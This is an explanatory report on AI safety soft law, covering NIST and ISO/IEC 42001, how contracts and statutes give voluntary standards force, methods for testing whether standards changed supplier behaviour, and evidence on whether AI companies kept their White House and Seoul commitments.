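# Voluntary and mandatory AI safety standards: whether they change supplier behaviour, and how contracts make them binding

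## What voluntary AI safety standards are and how they can become binding

A voluntary artificial intelligence (AI) safety standard is a published set of practices for building, testing, selling or using AI. No law requires organisations to follow it. Governments, international bodies and AI companies have written such standards. A typical one covers who in a firm is responsible for an AI system, how staff test it before release and what the firm tells customers about its limits. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most initiatives for managing AI risk remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into legal requirements.

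Governments use voluntary standards partly because legislation is slow. The legal scholar Tracy Pearl lists political gridlock, lawmakers' limited expertise and the speed of technological change among the barriers to regulating AI in the United States. Pearl argues that voluntary rules can adapt quickly and apply across borders, but that they are not binding and industry may come to dominate them.

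### Soft law and its forms

Lawyers class voluntary standards as soft law, meaning rules or promises that guide conduct but carry no legal penalty of their own, whereas hard law is the statutes and regulations that courts and regulators enforce. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University define soft law in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* as a programme that creates expectations "not directly enforceable by the government". Soft law can still have indirect consequences. A government that cannot fine a firm for ignoring its guidance may decline to buy from it, and a judge may read the guidance when somebody sues.

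Gutierrez and Marchant's project found 634 AI soft-law programmes published between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 onwards. Public bodies created 36%. Only about 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. The count predates almost every document that matters to AI buyers today, and it covers the content of the texts rather than the behaviour of firms. Still, it suggests that most people who drafted these programmes left others to decide how to enforce them.

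Soft law comes in several forms, and their names are a poor guide to which is which:

- **Government guidance** is advice from a public body to organisations at large. Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard of 2024, with its ten recommended practices called guardrails, belongs here despite its title, as does the document that succeeded it, the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025).
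- **Company pledges** are public promises by named firms, such as those that AI companies made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024. Some firms also publish a safety framework, an account of how they will find and limit severe risks from their most capable models.
- **Codes of practice** spell out conduct for a whole class of organisation. The G7 countries issued one for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, and according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), companies have been able to report their conduct against it through the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, since February 2025.
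- **Technical standards** are documents that specialist standards bodies draft and publish, often with numbered requirements that an outsider can check one by one.
- **Certification** is a statement by an independent body that an organisation meets a standard. Marchant, in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, counts certification programmes as soft law too, since nobody has to apply for the certificate.

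An official text can still be soft law. In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which set up a federal review of the most advanced AI models. Companies can choose to submit a model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, calls it a textbook example of soft law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) applies the same test more formally, classifying documents by legal status rather than practical effect. A regulator's statement of what it expects from firms therefore usually counts as soft law, however seriously firms take it.

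### Developers, deployers, suppliers and buyers

A developer builds or trains an AI model or system. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or services. A supplier, also known in contracts as the seller, vendor or contractor, sells an AI system or a service that uses one.

Suppose a city housing agency buys software that ranks tenants' repair requests by urgency. The software passes each request to a large language model that another company trained. The model maker is a developer, and so is the software firm, because it built a system around the model. The agency is both the buyer and the deployer. The software firm is the agency's supplier, and the model maker is the software firm's supplier. The agency has a contract with the software firm but ordinarily none with the model maker, although the model maker may be the only party that knows how the model was tested.

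Official definitions do not fully match this. The Australian Government's *Introduction to the standard* defines a deployer as anyone who "supplies or uses" an AI system to provide a product or service, which includes both the software firm and the agency. Its *Terms and definitions* adds "producer" for an organisation that designs and develops AI technology and "provider" for one that offers products or services using it. If a contract puts a duty on "the deployer" without defining the word, the agency and the firm could therefore each claim that the duty is the other's.

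### The two documents that contracts cite

The first is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency. In a 2020 statute, Congress directed NIST to produce the framework but did not require anyone to follow it. *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers the policies, roles and culture of the whole organisation. For a particular system, staff then "map" its context and possible harms, "measure" those risks, and "manage" them by deciding which to act on and how. NIST also lists the traits of a trustworthy system, including reliability, safety, security, transparency, privacy and the control of harmful bias. Organisations may apply the framework to varying degrees, so it has no pass mark. NIST added a companion, the Generative AI Profile, in July 2024, and its *AI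 Risk Management Framework* web page still describes the framework as "intended for voluntary use". The agency is now revising version 1.0, in part because the White House told it in 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

Two international standards bodies published the second document, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run its AI work. The requirements apply only to organisations that want to claim conformity. These organisations must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat risks, assess the impact of their AI systems, audit themselves, have top management review the results, and correct what went wrong. An annex lists controls they can draw on. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence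 — Management system* (2023) describes the approach as a practical way of managing risk across an organisation, rather than examining particular AI applications. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), India's word-for-word national version, calls adoption "a strategic decision for an organization".

An auditor can certify the software firm's management system against ISO/IEC 42001 because the standard's requirements are definite. But the certificate would cover how the firm runs its AI work, possibly in only one part of the business, and an auditor could issue it without checking whether the product ranks a gas leak above a dripping tap. The NIST framework covers individual systems, but a bare promise to "follow" it is hard to test. Neither document sets a minimum level of accuracy or safety for the repair software. Both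 are nonetheless well established. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) names ISO/IEC 42001 as one of the few texts that seem to have won out among soft-law efforts, and the Australian Government drew on both documents for its own standard.

### Five routes from voluntary text to legal or practical force

A voluntary standard becomes binding when someone attaches a consequence to ignoring it. The ways of doing this differ in who can enforce the standard and what conduct they can act against.

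**Reputation and customer demand.** A supplier that disregards a well-known standard can lose customers and investors and be criticised in the press. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre accordingly presents its practices to businesses as a way to build trust. This pressure depends on outsiders being able to see who follows the standard, and Liu points out that it can be hard to tell whether anyone has implemented a voluntary one.

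Under consumer law, a regulator or a customer may be able to take action against a supplier that falsely tells customers it follows a standard. Australia's consumer law prohibits misleading conduct and false representations. The risk comes from the supplier's own statement, so a supplier that never mentions the standard does not face it.

**A statute can refer to a voluntary document** and so give it a legal function without copying it into law. The weakest form is borrowing its vocabulary. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the European Union took the AI Act's definition of an AI system from the OECD's non-binding principles. A much stronger form is a presumption of conformity, under which an organisation that follows a code counts as meeting a legal duty unless someone shows otherwise. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*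 treats a voluntary code as legally significant only once it carries such a presumption and the duty is already in force, so a code issued while a government is still planning a law does not qualify.

Texas took a middle course by making compliance with a recognised framework part of a legal defence. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in effect since January 2026, the state attorney general can seek up to $200,000 for a violation that the firm cannot cure. A firm escapes liability if it found the violation through its own internal review while substantially complying with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Because the statute refers to the latest version, NIST can change what a firm must do to qualify for the defence without a vote in Texas. The defence has limited use because most of the prohibitions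 that apply to private firms require intent, such as the intent to discriminate unlawfully, so a firm that merely builds a careless product faces little liability under the statute.

Legislatures can withdraw the legal benefits they attach to voluntary standards. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have made compliance with the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 part of a legal defence, but it never took effect. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), the law that replaces it from January 2027 drops the duty to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The new law also drops the defences (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*), so companies that had adopted either document to qualify for them lost that reason within two years.

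When an injured person sues for negligence, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. A recognised standard can help to show what those steps were. A supplier may cite its compliance, and a claimant may cite the supplier's failure to comply, but neither is conclusive. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre warns Australian firms that poor risk management can amount to negligence if they owed a duty of care and the failure caused the harm. It is less clear how much weight judges will give to AI standards. The consultancy KPMG (2026) suggests only that a draft NIST profile on AI and cybersecurity may become a benchmark for diligence.

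**A contract** can make a standard binding between a buyer and a supplier, often by naming the document in its terms (lawyers call this incorporation by reference). If the supplier then fails to meet the standard, the buyer can pursue a breach of contract. This requires neither legislation nor an injured claimant. The Australian Government included procurement guidance in its 2024 standard so that deployers would get suppliers and developers to follow it "through contractual agreements". However, each contract binds only the parties to it. The housing agency can hold the software firm to the standard, but the clause doesn't protect the firm's other customers or bind the model maker.

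A single voluntary standard can gain force through several routes. Liu describes how NIST's Cybersecurity Framework began in 2014 as voluntary guidance for private infrastructure. In 2016 federal officials reorganised the annual security audits of government agencies around the framework's five functions. A year later the White House gave agencies 90 days to report how they were implementing it, and agencies that implemented it poorly risked cuts to their technology budgets. Procurement rules extended the framework to government contractors, other companies began to adopt it as their default, and states including Ohio and Utah gave firms with aligned security programmes a defence against lawsuits over data breaches. The framework is still voluntary for private infrastructure as a whole.

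Liu contrasts the cybersecurity framework with the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary blueprint that the Obama administration issued in 2012 and intended to make law. A 2015 draft bill would have let the Federal Trade Commission enforce it, but no member of Congress would sponsor the bill. Liu argues that the government had leverage over its agencies and contractors because it controlled their budgets and contract terms, but had nothing to withhold from Facebook because it was not a customer. Two cases cannot prove that purchasing power made the difference, and Liu acknowledges that privacy was also more divisive. But the explanation fits how the cybersecurity framework spread, starting with organisations that depended on federal money and then reaching others.

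### Changing practice and being able to compel it

Whether a standard changes what suppliers do is a separate question from whether anyone can enforce it. The software firm might read the NIST framework, start testing its product on requests from tenants who write poor English, and keep doing so for years, even though no contract or law requires it and it could stop tomorrow. Or it might sign a contract that names ISO/IEC 42001 and carry on exactly as before, without ever hearing from the agency, even though the agency would have the right to enforce the standard.

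The two questions also call for different evidence. To find out who can compel the firm, a lawyer reads the contract and the statutes and checks who promised what to whom. To find out whether a standard changed the firm's conduct, an investigator has to know what the firm would have done without it. The firm's signature is weak evidence of a change, because the firms most willing to promise a practice often already follow it.

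## How to test whether a standard changed supplier behaviour

An investigator needs to know what suppliers would have done without the standard, which evaluators call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe this, so the investigator has to estimate it, usually by watching similar suppliers that did not adopt the standard. The investigator first states which practice should change and records how common it was before the standard, then chooses suppliers for comparison, measures the practice again, and looks for other causes of any change.

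In *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, the political scientist Kathryn Harrison describes three benchmarks against which to compare conduct, in rising order of difficulty: conduct in a reference year, what would have happened without the programme, and what another policy, such as regulation, would have achieved. Many evaluations skip most of these comparisons. Harrison argues that evaluators who stop at the reference year almost certainly exaggerate a programme's effect, because market pressure and other laws would have produced some of the improvement anyway.

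### Stating the practice that should change

The practice being tested should be specific enough that two people who inspect a firm's records would agree on whether the firm follows it. "Manages AI risk responsibly" is too vague. For the firm that sells repair-ranking software to a housing agency, a measurable practice would be running the software on a fixed set of repair requests in poor English before each release and recording how it ranks them. Official texts are rarely this specific. To score companies on eight voluntary commitments, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to break the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

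A claim that a standard "worked" can refer to any of four things, and people often offer evidence of one as evidence of another.

| What happened | Evidence that would show it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Signing:** the firm promises to follow the standard | A dated signature or public statement | The firm never sets out how it will keep the promise |
| **Publishing:** the firm issues a testing policy | The policy, with its date and earlier versions | Staff ignore the policy, or its wording permits whatever they already do |
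| **Carrying out the practice:** staff run the tests | Test logs, release records or an outside inspection | The tests show that the software ranks these requests too low, and the firm releases it anyway |
| **Reducing harm:** fewer tenants wait too long for urgent repairs | Waiting times, compared with an estimate of what they would otherwise have been | Waits fall because the agency hired more plumbers |

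Twenty companies eventually signed the commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, which include publishing a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them had not published one by late 2025. That count depends on what qualifies as a framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists six signatories without one. The total reaches eight only if one also rejects IBM's summary of its existing governance practices and Samsung's framework, which covered AI on devices.

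Published frameworks are weak evidence of practice, partly because of how companies word them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve frameworks and found that most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. A company can comply with that wording almost whatever it does. Academic publishing shows how far practice can fall short of a published rule. Since 2023 every major publisher has told authors to disclose their use of AI, yet *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) reports disclosure rates of only 1–2% in the fields that researchers have measured, despite widespread use. The paper attributes this to incentives, since an author who discloses risks their own reputation while the benefits go to everyone.

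Measures of practice can also improve while harm gets worse. Canada requires industrial facilities to report the pollutants they release, and the total weight of on-site releases fell by 30% between 1993 and 1998. Harrison and a colleague adjusted the figures for toxicity and found that releases had risen by 9%. A count of AI tests could mislead in the same way if firms ran more tests but dropped the ones most likely to find serious faults.

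### Recording a baseline

The baseline has to come from before the standard could have had any effect, and the investigator should choose the date, not the firms. Canada launched a voluntary programme to cut toxic emissions in 1994 and let each facility pick any base year after 1987. By the end of 1998, participants reported a 67% reduction. Harrison points out that about half of that reduction happened before the programme began, and that firms could pick a year with unusually high emissions to make their progress look larger.

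The Seoul commitments raise the same problem, because some firms were already doing what they signed up to do. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the commitments drew on safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first of these company policies to September 2023, eight months before the summit. The commitments therefore can't have caused those three companies to adopt their frameworks, though they might have influenced later revisions or the frameworks that other companies published afterwards.

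Governments often circulate a standard in draft, and firms may start adapting then, so the baseline needs to predate the first public draft. If nobody measured supplier behaviour at the time, dated records such as old test logs and archived policies are better evidence than managers' memories.

### Choosing suppliers to compare

If careful firms sign first, signatories will look good even if the standard changed nothing. The first companies to make the White House commitments scored higher than those that joined later, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these early signatories were already more careful.

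But weaker performers can also be the first to join. Lange (2008), in *Evaluating Voluntary Programs with Spillovers*, studied a US government programme that encouraged power plants to sell their coal ash for uses such as concrete instead of dumping it. The first plants to join had generally been reusing less of their ash than others, and the industry's leaders joined later. Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, in The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, found that facilities that joined another US scheme, Performance Track, were no more environmentally responsible than similar facilities that stayed out. They differed most in their greater interest in community outreach. An investigator therefore has to check how signatories behaved before they joined instead of assuming that they were the best or worst firms.

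Random assignment would solve the problem because it makes the groups alike, even in ways nobody has measured. A government cannot randomly assign firms to adopt a voluntary standard, but it could draw lots to decide which firms get free help with the standard first, then compare them with those still waiting. Otherwise, the investigator can match signatories with non-signatories of similar size, sector and past conduct. The UK Government's *Magenta Book Annex A*, a guide to evaluation methods, warns that matching can only account for characteristics that appear in the data. It would therefore probably miss differences in how much chief executives privately worry about safety.

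Sometimes there are hardly any non-signatories to compare with, as at Seoul, where most of the leading Western AI developers signed. For such cases, the UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026) suggests methods that test a proposed chain of events against the records. For example, an evaluator could check whether the safety team cited the commitment when it asked for money, and whether the testing started after the money arrived. This evidence can support a claim that the standard contributed, but it cannot give a precise size for the effect.

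More often a comparison group exists, but nobody collects data on it. The US Environmental Protection Agency ran its Performance Track programme until 2009 without tracking non-members' emissions, and Coglianese and Nash conclude that the agency had no basis for its claims about the programme's effects.

### Measuring again

The investigator should ask the same firms the same question each time, using the same method. If the weakest firms drop out of the sample, the average rises even if no firm has improved.

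Surveys cost little to run, and much of the Australian evidence comes from them, but respondents tend to overrate their own firms and may have a motive to do so. Harrison notes that firms which join a programme to head off regulation want to persuade regulators that they have done a lot and would continue without a law. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) cite evidence of strategic bias in American firms' voluntary reports of greenhouse gas cuts, and so used legally required reports in their study of toxic emissions. The problem is especially serious for AI developers because, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes, they define safety, judge whether they have achieved it and interpret the results. Asking a firm for its latest test log is more informative than asking whether it tests.

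A company may follow a safety practice without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on a question when they found no adequate public evidence, so a company that kept its security measures confidential could score the same as one that had none. Similarly, about 98% of academic authors disclose no AI use, but this doesn't show that they avoided it. The data therefore needs a separate column for "no evidence found", to distinguish it from evidence that a practice is absent. This distinction matters even more when disclosure is part of the standard, because signatories will then seem to improve faster than others just by revealing more of what they already did.

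### Comparing the two changes

Suppose an investigator follows 40 suppliers that signed a testing standard and 40 that did not. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Share of suppliers that test their systems (invented) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
| Non-signatories | 30% | 45% | +15 points |
| **Difference between the changes** | | | **5 points** |

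From the signatories alone, the standard appears to have raised testing by 20 points. But testing also rose by 15 points among firms that never signed. The method called difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

(70 − 50) − (45 − 30) = 5 percentage points

Based on the change among non-signatories, testing among signatories would have risen from 50% to 65% without the standard. It actually reached 70%, so the estimated effect is 5 percentage points, or two firms in a group of 40. The UK Government's guide warns that small samples can hide a real effect or suggest one that does not exist, and a difference of two firms could easily be due to chance.

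The estimate depends on the parallel trends assumption, which is that both groups would have gained the same number of points without the standard. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) explains that nobody can test this directly, or observe the signatories without the standard once it is in force. If the groups moved in parallel for several years beforehand, the assumption is more believable but still unproven.

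The reason firms signed also matters. *Selection and parallel trends* (Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich, 2022) works out mathematically which ways of choosing to join are compatible with the assumption. A constant gap between the groups doesn't bias the estimate, because the subtraction removes it. But if firms signed because they had already budgeted for a testing team, their testing would have risen faster anyway, and the 5-point estimate would be too high.

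*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) recommends reporting how the estimated effect changes if the parallel-trends assumption is wrong. Testing among signatories rose by 20 points, from 50% to 70%. If it would have risen by 18 points without the standard, the effect is only 2 points, and if it would have risen by 20, there is no effect. The paper also recommends justifying the choice of scale, such as percentage points or proportional growth. Testing among non-signatories grew by half, from 30% to 45%. If testing among signatories would also have grown by half without the standard, it would have reached 75%, and the standard would seem to have reduced testing by 5 points.

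The comparison also goes wrong if the standard affects firms that didn't sign. Anyone can read a published standard, and a buyer who learns from it what to ask will probably ask every supplier. Suppose the standard caused 6 of the non-signatories' 15 points. Without it both groups would have gained only 9, so it raised testing by 11 points among signatories and by 6 among the rest. The subtraction still gives 5. That figure measures the extra effect of signing, which Zhou, Bi and Segerson (2020), in *Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects*, distinguish from the effect of the programme as a whole. Lyon and Maxwell (2007), in *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered*, go further: after the early phases of even a successful programme, it may be impossible to detect any difference between participants and others. (The bias can also run the other way. If signatories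 hired away their rivals' testers, the comparison would overstate the benefit.)

Lange's coal-ash study examined a programme that appears to have changed the behaviour of plants outside it. Plants that joined did no better than plants that did not, which the usual test would count as a failure. Yet reuse of coal ash rose overall, and among plants outside the programme it rose more in states with many members than in states with few. Lange argues that a programme deserves credit for such spillovers only if both groups improved and there is evidence tying the outsiders' improvement to the programme. Without the second condition, the sponsor of any failed programme could claim that its benefits had spread to everyone. Someone testing an AI standard could check whether non-signatories that share customers with signatories changed more than other non-signatories.

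### Looking for other causes

Difference-in-differences removes influences that affect signatories and non-signatories equally, but not a law or customer demand that falls mainly on signatories. Stelling and colleagues describe two such laws. California requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and developers can show compliance with the EU AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Many of the companies covered by these laws also signed at Seoul, so a framework one of them publishes now could be a response to the summit, to either law, or to all three.

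One test is to recalculate the results without the firms under the strongest outside pressure. Harrison did this with the Canadian pollution reports, which other writers had cited as proof that publicity alone makes firms clean up. Among facilities that reported every year, on-site releases fell by 37%. More than half of the reduction came from one Quebec plant that changed its process after governments took enforcement action, and much of the rest came from pulp and paper mills, which faced new regulations. Without that plant and the mills, releases rose by 7%.

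### A checklist for claims that a standard "worked"

- Is the claim about signing, publishing, carrying out a practice or reducing harm, and does the evidence concern the same thing?
- Is the practice definite enough for two people to agree on whether a firm follows it?
- How common was it before the standard, and who chose the starting date?
- How much did firms outside the standard change over the same period?
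- Why did the signatories sign, and were they already changing faster than other firms?
- Did anyone check the firms' own accounts, and how did the investigator count firms that disclosed nothing?
- Which laws or customer demands arrived at about the same time, and which firms did they affect?
- Could the standard have influenced the firms in the comparison group?
- How many firms would have to have acted differently for the result to disappear?

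## Whether AI developers kept their voluntary commitments

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises to the White House about safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The promises were to last until regulations covered the same issues. President Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete", but the White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept them.

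Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough check. They took 30 yes-or-no indicators from the wording of the commitments and scored 16 companies on each. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, leaving out leaks and news reports. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
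|---|---|
| Try to make their own models misbehave before release, with outside help (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Help people identify AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% |
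| Research risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy | 55% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges and educate the public | 35% |

Companies scored 53% on average, or 52% according to Wang and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

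The two figures for model weights differ because the paper scores Palantir inconsistently. Its abstract and introduction count Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, which gives an average of 17%, but its detailed score tables give Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23%. Protecting weights is the worst-kept promise on either figure, at least as far as outsiders can see. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so a company has good reason to keep some of its defences secret. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

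The 92% average for identifying AI-generated content overstates compliance, because half the companies made no audio or image models and scored well by default. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. The scoring was lenient elsewhere too. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

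### Why the scores do not show that the pledge worked

The study measures what companies had disclosed at one date. It has no baseline from before July 2023 and no comparison group of companies that did not sign, so it cannot show how much any signatory changed. Its automated search covered actions since the beginning of 2023, six months before anyone signed, so a company could score a point for something it was already doing. For example, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a company that wants to sell a model has to tell people what it can do.

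A company that scored zero on a promise may still have kept it, because only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about what they were doing.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. The July signatories and the Forum members were almost the same companies, so any effect of committing early is hard to separate from any effect of the Forum's technical guidance. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Forum, and the seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September group's average. The researchers also awarded one indicator, on sharing information about risks, largely on the basis of Forum membership, which accounts for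 about 3 points of the 33-point gap between members and non-members. The rest could reflect the Forum's work, or the fact that its members were large companies with more staff to write safety documents and more reason to publish them.

Journalists had found similar weaknesses earlier. A year after the first signatures, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta all paid outsiders for finding flaws but excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that the promise was vague enough for such a programme to comply. At the time, OpenAI's programme excluded all problems with its models. By the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues had given it full marks for rewarding outside reports, so either OpenAI had improved the programme or their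 test was easier.

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future pledges:

- **Be precise.** A commitment should state its goal and what evidence would be enough to show that a company has met it.
- **Fit the commitment to the company.** The White House asked much the same of all 16 signatories, including firms that mostly do not build models and so have few weights to protect.
- **Let the public check.** Companies could, for instance, publish a report six months after signing that lists what they did about each promise, and whether they would have done it anyway.

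The last of these would supply some of the evidence the study lacks on what companies would have done without the commitments, although it would come from the companies themselves. The middle one also matters to buyers, because a supplier that rents access to another company's model, like the firm selling repair-ranking software to a housing agency, could truthfully sign a pledge to guard its model weights and have nothing to do, since it holds no weights.

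### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies made promises that went further, and four more joined later. Each company promised to assess the risks of its most advanced models, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain what it planned to do if a model reached one. If a company could not bring the risk back below the threshold, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". As ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records, the companies also agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris, which made the deadline 10 February 2025.

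Whether a company published a framework by a given date is easier to check than anything in the White House text. An early version of METR's list shows 11 frameworks, with xAI's still marked as a draft. The list is undated, so it gives only a rough idea of how many had been published around the deadline. Nvidia published later, bringing the total to 12 out of 20 companies.

METR lists six signatories without a framework: the Chinese companies 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, along with Inflection AI, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Depending on whether the documents from IBM and Samsung count as frameworks, between 30% and 40% of signatories still lacked one well after the deadline, although this was the simplest part of the commitment.

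Some of the developers that did publish left out part of what they had promised. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracked the commitments, concluded just after the deadline that most of the original 16 had not fully kept the promise. It named Meta and xAI, which had each published a document, and Mistral, which had not.

In a later comparison, from December 2025, METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability (such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon) at which the company must add safeguards. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six set both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Seoul text covered both development and deployment, so on this reading fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had turned its most demanding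 promise into company policy.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation SaferAI, looked more closely at the same twelve companies' frameworks. They scored each framework against 65 weighted criteria they had adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its own decisions.

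Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap between the best practices and the median was widest on governance, where the best practices combined would have scored 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and most had no senior executive whose job was to manage risk. Other industries have long done both, so the immaturity of AI science doesn't explain their absence. That explanation is more plausible for risk analysis, where the methods are still being developed and even the best practices combined would have scored only 39%.

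No company at Seoul committed to managing risk as a nuclear plant does, and a framework could satisfy the Seoul text and still score badly against SaferAI's criteria. A low mark therefore does not show that a company broke its promises.

Their findings on wording are more relevant to whether anyone can tell if a promise has been kept. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used terms such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. It was often unclear who would make the final decision. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying what they would be.

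If a company promises to pause work on a model when its risks become unacceptable, but continues after worrying test results, an outsider cannot tell whether it broke its promise or judged the risk acceptable. If the company's framework never defined "unacceptable risk", the company may not be able to tell either. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks may work better as tools for companies' own use than as a way for others to hold them to account.

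### Whether promises held under competition

A promise to pause requires nothing of a company until its models get close to the threshold. It then becomes hard to keep, especially if rivals are getting close at the same time.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, offers the clearest test. In May 2025, while preparing to launch Claude Opus 4, the company found that it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached one of the policy's thresholds. As a precaution, it applied the next level of protection, with tighter security for the model's weights and stronger defences against jailbreaks. The company followed its published policy even though this was a burden. But it still released the model, so the episode does not show whether it would have been willing to stop.

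Nine months later, in a February 2026 revision of the policy, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause model development if its safety measures were inadequate, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The company cited collective action problems. The argument in such cases is that a developer that pauses alone loses ground to competitors that keep building equally dangerous models, so the world is hardly safer and the most cautious company has less influence. The policy director at METR, which had helped develop the original policy, called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI, and worried that without clear thresholds the risks could rise gradually, with no single point at which anyone objected.

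Anthropic may well be right about the incentives, but its promise was supposed to withstand competition, which was foreseeable in 2023. The abandoned commitment closely resembled the one that Anthropic and 19 other companies had made at Seoul. Nobody could enforce either commitment, so Anthropic could change its policy by publishing a new version. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 onwards.

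A company ought to update its policy when it learns something about its models, so frequent revision is not in itself a bad sign. But Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell an improvement from a retreat when a company provides no log of its changes and the reasons for them.

Several companies' safety frameworks measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. This is reasonable to a point, because withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is freely available. However, one careless release can then allow every company using this measure to accept more risk without breaking its own rules.

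Testing can also be rushed when a launch date is fixed. In 2024 a whistleblower told the Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed internal safety tests of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. "We basically failed at the process," the whistleblower said, as quoted by Transformer. This is one insider's account of one launch, but it shows why a company that says it "tested" a model should also say how long the testing took and whether the results could have delayed the release.

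Developers often publish no results from the safety tests they promised to run. By the end of 2024, only five of the 16 White House signatories (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had publicly reported safety evaluations to the standard that Wang and colleagues required. In China, 17 companies pledged in December 2024 to assess models before making them public. A survey of Chinese developers by the consultancy Concordia AI found that only three of 13 had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but did not release the results. These companies may have tested far more than they disclosed, but unpublished tests cannot give outsiders the confidence that the promises were meant to provide.

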